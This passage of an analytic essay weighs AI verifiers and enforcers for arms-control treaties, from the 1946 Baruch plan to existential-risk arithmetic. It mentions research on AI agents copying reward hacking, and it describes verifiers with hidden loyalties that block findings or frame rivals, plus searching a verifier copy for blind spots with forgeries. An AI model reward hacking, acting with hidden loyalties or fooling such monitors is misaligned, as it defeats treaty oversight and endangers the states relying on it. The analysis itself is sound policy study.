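Extra copies of an AI verifier correct only random errors. If three independent inspectors each have a 10% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if three identical copies examine the same evidence and share a blind spot that hides 10% of violations, all three will miss the same 10%.

Each government keeps a copy of the AI verifier to check it for hidden loyalties, but a government that plans to cheat can also use its copy to search for blind spots in advance. Suppose one forged record in 1,000 would fool the verifier. A government that tried 5,000 forgeries on its copy would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it at every site. It could not test that many forgeries on a human inspector. The parties could make this harder by choosing at random among several quite different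 verifiers, but they would then have to inspect and trust them all.

Verifiers that work together may learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that AI agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Those agents were not checking treaties, so the evidence is indirect, but it is still a good reason to have verifiers reach their conclusions separately before comparing them.

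### One verifier from each side

Rivals could each build a verifier and run both on the same evidence. Neither would then have to trust the other's engineers to catch cheating, and a loyalty hidden in one verifier would not affect the other. If each catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses an innocent state 2% of the time, the results depend on how many accusations count as a finding:

| Rule | Violations caught | Innocent states accused |
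|---|---|---|
| Either verifier is enough | 99% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.04% |

These figures assume that the two verifiers are honest and make their mistakes independently. If both must agree before a violation is declared, a verifier secretly loyal to its makers can block any finding against them. If a finding by either one is enough, that verifier can frame the other side. When the two disagree, the governments are left arguing over compliance, as Washington and Moscow were over the Siberian radar.

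Two verifiers built by rival states would probably make some of the same mistakes. Developers in rival countries train their models on much of the same text, by similar methods, and may buy chips from the same factories. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of violations. Both would miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but about 5% if half of each verifier's misses came from shared faults. Neither could find a document that the host withheld from both. Each state would also have to let a machine built by its rival read its secrets, so it would need even stronger assurance that nothing could leak out.

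### Better than no agreement

Supporters reply that verification only has to make a deal look better than the alternative, and this applies to capture too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, imperfect monitoring is enough as long as it does not help one side attack the other. States also use human inspectorates even though they are imperfect.

Capture can break that condition, because a captured verifier may leave a state worse off than having no agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state if the verifier is honest, and having no agreement is worth 0. If a captured verifier would overlook some cheating, an outcome worth −5, the state should sign unless it thinks the chance of capture is above 67%. If a captured verifier would reveal the location of the state's missiles, an outcome worth −40, the state should refuse once that chance passes 20%. States could therefore accept a verifier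 they only partly trust if it saw little that would help an attacker. They should require much more confidence in a verifier that reads military files, and more still in an AI enforcer with weapons.

### Finding out whether rivals could trust one

Researchers could measure how often separately built verifiers miss the same violations. Teams in rival countries would each build a verifier, and a third team would prepare 1,000 sets of records, each with a hidden violation. If each verifier missed 100 violations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same ones. If they instead had 60 misses in common, the second verifier would add much less protection than expected. The third team should also spend several months practising against copies of both verifiers, because a real cheater would do the same.

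Showing that governments would believe the results would be harder. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, while methods for examining an AI system's internals do not yet give evidence that experts would universally accept. Until they do, an AI verifier's conclusions will be most convincing when it can point to a seal, a sample or a photograph that people on both sides can examine.

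The IAEA and the OPCW could run AI verifiers alongside their human inspectors for some years, with rival governments agreeing beforehand on the model, the evidence and the questions. This would show how governments respond when a model they helped choose produces findings against them. If they usually accepted the findings, or pointed to errors that others could confirm, an AI verifier might avoid some of the suspicion that surrounded the Douma report. If they simply claimed that the AI was under someone else's control, making it more accurate would do little to help.

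## Whether states would accept a permanent enforcer, and at what price

If a state can leave a treaty on six months' notice, its rivals have a reason to prepare for its withdrawal. Even if everyone complies, each state keeps enough weapons, or factories to make them, in case another leaves, and those preparations worry the others. An arrangement that can compel its members removes this fear because it does not depend on what they will want later. It is in effect a government over governments, at least for weapons, and so ends the anarchy that Herz blamed for the security dilemma.

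Rivals sometimes stop fearing each other without an enforcer, as the United States and Canada did, but political change brought that about and could reverse it. Only an arrangement that can compel states to comply would end the security dilemma by design. To accept one, states would have to give up sovereignty, the right to the final say over their own affairs.

### The plans of 1946

The great powers have seriously discussed a step in this direction once. In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department. The report rejected a simple ban and concluded that inspection "holds no promise of adequate security". It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safe work, such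 as most research, under licence.

This authority could not have compelled anyone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected any United Nations guard at the plants to be little more than a token. Safety would come from spreading the plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would clearly warn the other countries, and an arms race would follow. The consultants thought the country that seized the plants would need at least a year to make enough bombs to influence a war.

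Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, called in *The Baruch Plan* for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

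The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, violators would face only the laws of their own country, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Without Soviet agreement the plan could not go ahead, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

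*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives several reasons why the negotiations over international control of nuclear weapons failed, each of which would have been enough on its own. One was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to go ahead. Gromyko's Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm first, with only a promise in return.

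Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted a deal very much. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might lock in the American lead. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials saw the bomb as their answer to the larger Soviet army in Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built it, thought the United States could give it up only once there was an enforceable ban on war.

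Baruch's fight over the veto was largely irrelevant, as Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and others objected at the time. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could punish it only by going to war, and they could do that whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had demanded sure punishment but proposed no enforcer, so in practice that role would have fallen to the United States.

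An AI enforcer would fill that gap. A sealed AI inspector might also have helped with the order of the steps, by holding the results of the Soviet survey until the Americans had handed over their bombs. But neither would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb.

The episode is still somewhat encouraging, because a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon made giving it up official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of the bomb and the shock of a terrible war, and warn that such support can be shallow and cynical. They point out that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A state that agreed to limits on AI might therefore be giving up more.

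### Two unions that went further

The American states created an enforcer. Under their first constitution, Congress had to ask them for money and soldiers. The constitution that took effect in 1789 let the federal government tax people directly and raise its own army. It also forbade the states to keep troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, though they kept their militias.

Seventy-two years later they were at war. Eleven southern states had declared that they had left the union, whose constitution neither allowed nor expressly forbade secession. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Supporters of an AI enforcer can fairly reply that the federal government, whose army had only about 16,000 men in 1861, was too weak to deter them from leaving.

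But the war was about slavery, which the Constitution of 1787 had protected. It counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slave states more power, and it blocked any federal ban on importing slaves until 1808. An enforcer strong enough to hold every state to those terms might have prevented the war but also preserved slavery.

Members of the European Union share a body of law and a court that can fine them, but they keep their own armies, and France keeps its nuclear weapons. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the discipline of judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. This kind of enforcement works only on a state that wants to stay in the union, and Britain left in 2020 under an exit clause.

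War between France and Germany has become almost unthinkable, which is good evidence that states can escape a security dilemma without an enforcer. But both were democracies that faced a common enemy under American protection. The United States and China have no common enemy or outside protector.

### Is a world state inevitable?

Some theorists think states will end up under a common authority whatever they now prefer. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued this in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), where he defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He described two forces that push towards it. People and groups struggle for recognition, meaning they want others to accept them as equals with rights of their own. Anarchy also makes it increasingly dangerous to deny them recognition, because wars between states become more destructive.

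In Wendt's account the world passes through five stages:

1. States recognize no rules and may destroy each other.
2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes without violence.
4. They also defend each other against any attacker.
5. They accept a common authority that can command the response, possibly using national armies.

Each earlier stage is unstable because somebody still lacks secure recognition. Wendt guessed that the last stage would arrive within 100 to 200 years.

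Wendt is a leading constructivist, one of the scholars who hold that world politics depends on people's ideas and choices. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that an inevitable world state would leave little room for those choices. Shannon argued that a world state is possible, but that people could refuse it and that history can also move backwards.

Shannon's argument is stronger. Instability in the present system does not determine its outcome, and a nuclear war could end the system before a world state forms. Wendt's argument also supports an AI enforcer less than it seems to. He expects a world state to last because people accept it as legitimate. People who obeyed an enforcer only because it was stronger would still lack recognition and have reason to resist.

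### What governments say now

The leaders of the two main AI powers currently speak against letting machines control the use of force. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

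*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders also differ on rules for AI in general. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

An AI enforcer that used force on its own judgment would break the rule Bessent described. The obvious remedy is to require a person's approval, but then it matters whose approval it is:

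| Who must approve the use of force | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Both governments | The offender can block its own punishment |
| Either government alone | Each can turn the enforcer on the other |
| An outside panel | Both governments will try to control the panel |
| Nobody | People have lost control of the enforcer |

If both governments must approve enforcement, the offender could veto its own punishment, which was Baruch's objection to the veto. This time the veto would matter, because the enforcer could not act without both approvals. A compromise would let the enforcer act unless both governments told it to stop. The offender could not then block enforcement alone, but a wrongly accused state could stop the enforcer only if its rival agreed.

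Statements from one summit show how far the idea is from present policy, but they are weak evidence of what governments will accept in thirty years, particularly if their armies come to depend on AI. Any American president who wanted to hand over command of the armed forces permanently would also need the support of Congress and probably a constitutional amendment.

### What a permanent bargain would fix in place

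A settlement that rivals accept will roughly match what each could gain by refusing it, so it favours whoever is strong when they sign. The United Nations shows how long that advantage can last. In 1945 its 51 founding members gave five countries permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. The organization now has 193 members, and India, the most populous, was still under British rule then. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs the agreement of all five, so none of them can lose its seat against its will.

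A permanent enforcer would also preserve any mistakes in the agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could itself be an existential risk. States could instead renew and correct their agreement from time to time, but it might collapse before they could correct it. Suppose good terms are worth 100, and permanently bad terms and a collapse are each worth −100. If the terms have a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, locking them in has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If a renewable agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing and otherwise ends up with good terms, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. When the two bad outcomes are equally bad, states should lock in the terms only if the terms are less likely to be seriously wrong than a renewable agreement is to collapse.

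The leaders who sign may also benefit in ways that harm their people. In 1820 the rulers of Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau that they would put down revolutions in other states, by force if necessary. The next year an Austrian army restored the absolute power of the king of Naples. The three monarchies did not fight each other until 1866, so for decades rulers kept peace among themselves while using force against their subjects.

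An AI enforcer could do the same job without soldiers who might sympathize with the crowd. Rulers would have good reason to ask for such protection, since a guaranteed hold on power would make the deal more attractive to them. Referendums and votes in parliament would give the public a say in some countries, but a dictator could rig both.

### Racing to make threats

A state that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side then has to choose between giving way and disaster.

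In the earlier dispute, states A and B both prefer peace if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory. Suppose they would normally settle on 0.6. If A first programs its forces to attack unless it gets 0.69, B's best choice is to accept the remaining 0.31, since war is worth only 0.3 to it. If B moves first, it can demand 0.49 and leave A with 0.51. If each binds itself to its demand before seeing the other's, the demands add up to 1.18 and the states fight.

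| | B holds back | B races to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| **A races to commit** | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.39 |

A's payoff is listed first. When both states race, each has a 45% chance of committing first, and there is a 10% chance that they commit together and go to war. The contest over who gets to make the threats is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up slightly worse off than if they had both held back.

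B could try to defend itself by announcing that it will never accept less than 0.4 from a state that makes such threats. If A learns of this before committing to its threat, it gains nothing by making it. But if A has already committed, B's refusal leads to war.

It would be safer for both states to agree early not to make automatic threats, and to let each other inspect their military AI for such threats. The language of the November summit could be useful here. A threat that a person has to approve is less binding than one that a machine will carry out without approval, so a verified rule on human involvement would slow the race to make automatic threats. The same rule would also be an obstacle to an automatic enforcer.

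### Asking for less

Many of these objections are weaker if the enforcer does less. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions, among other goals, maintaining a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. An enforcer limited to that ban would leave borders, laws and economies to ordinary politics, and a mistake in its instructions would do less harm than a mistake in a constitution for the world.

An enforcer with a narrow job may still need a lot of power. To stop a great power from building a banned weapon, it must either defeat that state's other forces or control something the weapon requires. It might hold locks on enrichment plants or on large groups of AI chips, although a determined state could eventually build replacements. Groves's objection, that a ban on one weapon favours whoever is stronger in the others, also remains. A ban on the bomb in 1946, for example, would have favoured the Soviet army.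 States might therefore refuse a narrow ban unless it came with wider limits.

Rules for amendment would let the parties correct mistakes, but any rule that makes good changes easier makes bad ones easier too. Suppose five powers vote on each proposal. Each has a 70% chance of supporting a change that is needed and a 30% chance of supporting one that would wreck the agreement, and they decide independently:

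| Votes required | Needed change passes | Ruinous change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 84% | 16% |
| Four of five | 53% | 3% |
| All five | 17% | 0.2% |

The parties could require a simple majority to change technical definitions and unanimity to end the ban, but they would then argue over which changes were technical.

States could also extend the enforcer's term gradually, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. In the last few years of a fixed term, everyone would prepare for the day it ends. A rolling term avoids this. The enforcer would have thirty years left, and each passing year would add another unless a party objected. An objection would start a thirty-year countdown, during which the enforcer would still stop everyone from arming and the parties could negotiate new terms.

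A rolling term would delay the danger by decades and let states leave a bad bargain, but it would not remove the security dilemma completely, since a rival could also leave. A state that expected to grow much stronger might still object early, but it would have to live under the old terms for thirty years first. Governments could start with something much smaller, such as a ban on a single weapon with ten years' notice of withdrawal instead of six months. Even that would go well beyond what the great powers have accepted in arms treaties so far.

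## How small risks of failure add up over centuries

Even a small chance of failure each century adds up for an agreement meant to last forever. If an arrangement between rivals had a 99% chance of preventing an existential catastrophe each century, it would probably protect humanity for the next thousand years, but probably not for the next ten thousand. Whether AI could permanently lower existential risk therefore depends on how much risk an agreement would leave and whether that risk would stay low.

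### If the risk never falls

*High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model that Thorstad credits to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

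At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century, regardless of the initial risk. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Harris explains why in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper. When the risk is high, the future is probably short, so saving it gains little. When the risk is low, halving it makes only a small difference to the chance of survival.

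Permanent reductions are worth more. If r starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth just over half a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. But even the larger cut would leave a risk of 2% per century, at which humanity would more likely than not die out within 3,500 years. Ending great-power rivalry would therefore not be enough to make humanity safe for good, even if it removed nine-tenths of all existential risk.

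### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis replaces the constant risk with two levels. The risk is r for the first N centuries and then falls to a lower level, r_l, for good. The expected value of the future becomes

[1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first part can never exceed four centuries if r is 20%. A long future has to come from the second part, which multiplies the chance of surviving the perils by the value of a future at the lower risk. The table gives the total in centuries, with r at 20%:

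| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 641 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 1,077 | 4 |

The period of peril has to be short because few civilizations would survive a long one. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person facing a weekend of this risk has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the one facing a year will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left. If the risk of extinction were 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries would be about 1 in 70,000.

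The later risk, r_l, has to be very low because the expected length of a safe future is roughly 1/r_l centuries. If risk falls from 20% to 1% per century, a humanity that has survived the perils can still expect only about a hundred more centuries. A fall to 1% also gives little support to the claim that reducing risk today has astronomical value. With two centuries of peril, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1%, and 160 centuries if it is 0.01%.

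Surviving for a billion years is much harder still. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that even a tiny chance of lasting that long requires an extremely low risk per century. For a chance of one in 100 million, the risk must be below two in a million. At a constant one in a million per century, the figure from Shulman's exchange with a reader, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. AI police that enforced treaties for billions of years would therefore have to keep making the world safer.

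### From missed cheating to catastrophe

For a world with a verified agreement, the later risk is the residual hazard, the chance per century of existential catastrophe that remains after the agreement and its verification are in place. Nobody has measured it, but some invented numbers show how it would depend on verification. Suppose states make two serious attempts to cheat each century, inspectors miss 5% of them, and one missed attempt in ten ends in existential catastrophe. The residual hazard is then

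2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1% per century. An inspectorate that catches 95% of serious cheating would be extremely good by historical standards, but humanity would still have only a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries.

To reduce the hazard to 0.01% through detection alone, inspectors could miss only 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000. Deterrence requires a far lower detection rate, since a modest chance of being caught can be enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

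Testers would also struggle to show that a verifier had reached this standard. If it caught all 6,000 staged attempts to cheat in a test, they could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than one in 2,000, provided that real cheats used similar methods. Collecting the same evidence from real attempts, at two a century, would take 3,000 centuries.

Several smaller improvements could together achieve the same result. If attempts fell to one every five centuries, inspectors missed 1% of them, and one missed attempt in twenty ended in catastrophe, the hazard would also be 0.01% per century. Better relations between states or stronger deterrence might reduce the number of attempts. Missed attempts would do less harm if countries had good defences against pandemics, or if no single weapon could kill everyone. A verifier that is merely very good could therefore be part of a very safe world,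 but other things would have to provide much of the safety.

Catching a cheat can also be dangerous. Suppose one caught attempt in a thousand leads to a war that ends civilization, because the cheat refuses to back down. With two attempts a century, that adds about 0.2% to the hazard, twenty times the target of 0.01%. Better detection can reduce this risk only by discouraging attempts.

### Risks outside the agreement

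An agreement on weapons does not reduce the risk from asteroids, and it may do little to prevent a pandemic that starts in a private laboratory or to stop an AI system that its makers cannot control. Better verification cannot lower the total risk below the sum of these other risks. If the agreement leaves a hazard of 0.01% per century and all other dangers add up to 0.5%, humanity can expect to survive about 195 more centuries. Perfect verification would raise that to 199.

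Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, which equals the whole target of 0.01%. Adding the two risks would halve the expected future from about 10,000 centuries to 5,000. People might lower the natural risk, for example by learning to deflect asteroids. But *High risk, low reward* notes that Ord and others consider research on deflection a bad idea for now, because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth.

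Thorstad shows how much these background risks can change an estimate. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one calculation, they estimated that it would cost $18–50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because some other catastrophe would probably soon destroy the future the programme had saved. A treaty on a single weapon will likewise add much more to humanity's expected future if people also bring the other large risks under control.

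### Why a chance of safety counts for so much

The calculations so far treat the level of risk as known. Shulman objects that nobody knows it, and that a fair chance of reaching a safe and stable state is enough to make the expected future very long. He thinks people could conclude otherwise only if they were well over 99% sure that humanity will never reach such a state.

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century and is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The expected future is 4 centuries in the first case and 9,999 in the second, for an average of about 5,000. Someone who averaged the risks first would get about 10% per century and an expected future of only 9 centuries. That answer is wrong because the risk is either 20% or 0.01%, not 10%. At a 10% risk, the chance of surviving fifty centuries would be about 0.5%. The true chance is about 50%, nearly all of it from the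 case where the risk is 0.01%.

Economists give a future benefit less weight the further away it is, and the discount rate sets how fast the weight shrinks. Extinction risk works the same way, since a benefit in a later century counts only if somebody is alive to enjoy it. Shulman cites Weitzman (1998), *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which showed that people who are unsure of the rate should average the weights rather than the rates. The weights given by high rates soon shrink to almost nothing, so over long periods the average depends almost entirely on the lowest rate.

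This does not depend on each possible world having a constant risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves a similar result for weights that shrink more slowly as time passes. The right long-run rate is then the harmonic mean of the possible rates, which depends mostly on the low ones. If rates of 20% and 0.01% are equally likely, the harmonic mean is about 0.02%.

Even a small chance of safety therefore makes the expected future much longer. With a 1% chance of the 0.01% world and a 99% chance of the 20% world, the expected future is 104 centuries, compared with 4 if safety were impossible. This is a good reason to work towards a safe state, but in that example humanity still has a 99% chance of living in the dangerous world, where it would probably die out within a few centuries.

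The safe world also has to be permanent. Weitzman warned that his result eventually fails if low rates can last a very long time but not forever. Suppose the safe world has a 0.1% chance each century of collapsing back into the dangerous one. Its expected future falls from about 10,000 centuries to about 900, and the average over both possibilities falls from 5,000 to about 460. Even with that risk, the arrangement would be far more durable than any arms treaty so far.

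Danger could also return without anyone breaking an agreement, for instance through a new technology that the negotiators did not foresee. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* models several periods of high risk, which it calls great filters. Under its default assumptions, a second such period lowers the value of reducing risk today by only about a quarter. But it also suggests that actions taken now are unlikely to reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would often have taken similar steps later. Defenders of a permanent AI enforcer have to explain why its effects would last longer.

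### Survival as evidence

Some critics of the simple model add that the risks in successive centuries are not independent. A civilization that has survived 79 centuries was probably safer than average all along, so it is also likely to survive the 80th. Similarly, a sports team that wins far more games than expected is more likely to be a good team than a weak one that got lucky.

The example with equal odds of 20% and 0.01% shows how large this effect can be:

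| Centuries survived | Chance that the world is the dangerous one | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The average risk falls a thousandfold because most of the dangerous worlds have ended, even though neither kind of world becomes safer. People alive today cannot count on being among the survivors, and they still face a 10% risk this century.

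A wider range of possible risks has a similar effect. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a result by Sozou for a constant but unknown hazard that follows a particular distribution, in which small hazards are more likely than large ones. A known risk of 1% per century would give humanity less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, but if 1% were only the average of such a distribution, the chance would be about 9%. *Why wait?* (2026) gives a more general version, in which a wide spread of hazards makes the effective discount rate decline over time.

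However, it takes a long time to tell a fairly safe world from a very safe one by whether it survives. Starting from even odds, people would need about 13 centuries without catastrophe to be 95% sure that the risk per century was 0.01% and not 20%. To rule out a risk of 1% with the same confidence, they would need about 300 centuries. A verified agreement could therefore look successful for thousands of years and still carry a hundred times more risk than its designers intended.

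Inspectors' mistakes are probably not independent either. In the earlier example, inspectors missed 5% of attempts at random, which led to a 1% risk per century. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that the verifier has a permanent blind spot that every cheat can exploit, and that otherwise it misses nothing. The risk in the first century is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 100 centuries rises from 37% to 95%. The danger now comes from the possible blind spot, so looking for it before anyone relied on the verifier would be very valuable.

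### How much credence a safe state deserves

Thorstad does not accept that a claim deserves a substantial probability simply because it would matter a great deal if true. Shulman needs the strong hypothesis that the risk is high today, will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks each part needs serious evidence, and does not find it obvious that the whole deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. At one in 100,000, the chance of a world with 0.01% risk per century would add only about a tenth of a century to the expected length of the future.

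He also notes that people can always name more scenarios with enormous stakes. If a tiny chance of a billion peaceful years is a reason to act, so is a tiny chance that a tyrant gains control of the same enforcement technology and rules for just as long. Listing such possibilities isn't enough without an argument about how likely each one is. A supporter who relies on small probabilities at several steps also has to multiply them, which makes the overall probability even smaller.

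This objection applies to the case for an AI enforcer, which depends on the seven premises set out earlier. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all seven have about a 0.8% chance of being true together. Even that chance would raise the expected length of the future from 4 centuries to about 80 if success reduced the risk to 0.01%. At 10% each, the chance that all seven are true is one in ten million, and the gain almost disappears. Shulman's argument therefore holds even if there is considerable doubt about every premise, but not if most of them are very unlikely.

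Thorstad's critics reply that he has no neutral way to decide which claims start out implausible. A safe future also differs from an arbitrary story of equal detail, because most people want to survive and some will work to make the future safe. That seems a fair reason to put its probability well above one in 100,000, although wanting safety has not yet led the great powers to agree on how to achieve it.

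Much of Thorstad's case against the hypothesis also leaves AI out. He set aside arguments based on AI in his 2022 forum post and in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, where he says that they raise too many questions for one paper. He mainly examines three other reasons to expect the danger to pass: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets.

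Thorstad's discussion of wisdom comes closest to the idea of ending rivalry. A government responsible for 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it governed all of humanity, but for China or India the increase would be only about sixfold. Thorstad concludes that unity could make existential risk at most about twenty times more important to those in charge, far less than the hypothesis needs. But this estimate covers only how much they would care about the danger. Ending the security dilemma would also remove one reason states create it, which is that they build dangerous weapons out of fear of each other.

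Thorstad considers the argument from wealth one of the best for expecting risk to fall. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they eventually spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, and that each country would rather leave the cost of safety to the others. An enforceable agreement could help with the second problem by making every country pay its share.

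### Whether verifiers would learn faster than cheats

For an agreement to make the world permanently safe, its error rate would have to keep falling, or at least start extremely low and never rise. Muñoz Morán shows that the expected value of the future stays finite as long as the risk settles at any level above zero, under all the patterns of growth that the report considers. Only a risk that keeps falling towards zero could give humanity a real chance of never facing catastrophe. The invented agreement, which starts with a miss rate of 5% and a hazard of 1%, shows how much depends on the direction of change:

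| What happens to the miss rate | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| It halves every century | 98% | 98% |
| It stays at 5% | 90% | 37% |
| It grows by a tenth every century until inspectors miss everything | 85% | Almost zero |

After ten centuries, the three agreements would be hard to tell apart by their records, because most of them would have had no catastrophe.

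Engineers have often cut failure rates greatly, and some of Thorstad's readers think that a civilization trying to survive should be at least as hard to break as an aeroplane. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. A verifier could improve in the same way after each attempt to cheat that it caught, and every copy could get the improvement at once.

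Unlike the metal in an aircraft wing, a state that plans to cheat looks for a way past the inspectors, and it can wait decades for a new technology that the verifier has never seen. The verifier also learns least from its worst errors, since nobody may discover a missed attempt until it is too late to fix anything. With only two serious attempts a century, it would have very few real cases to learn from.

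The verifier could also learn from staged attempts at cheating. If some AI systems invented new ways to cheat every year and others learned to detect them, the verifier might encounter most methods before any state tried them. This works only if the inspectors' AI is at least as inventive as the cheats' AI, which an agreement could encourage by giving the inspectors the best systems available. The parties would then have to trust the inspectors with more powerful AI than any of them had, and any danger the inspectors' AI posed would add to the total risk.
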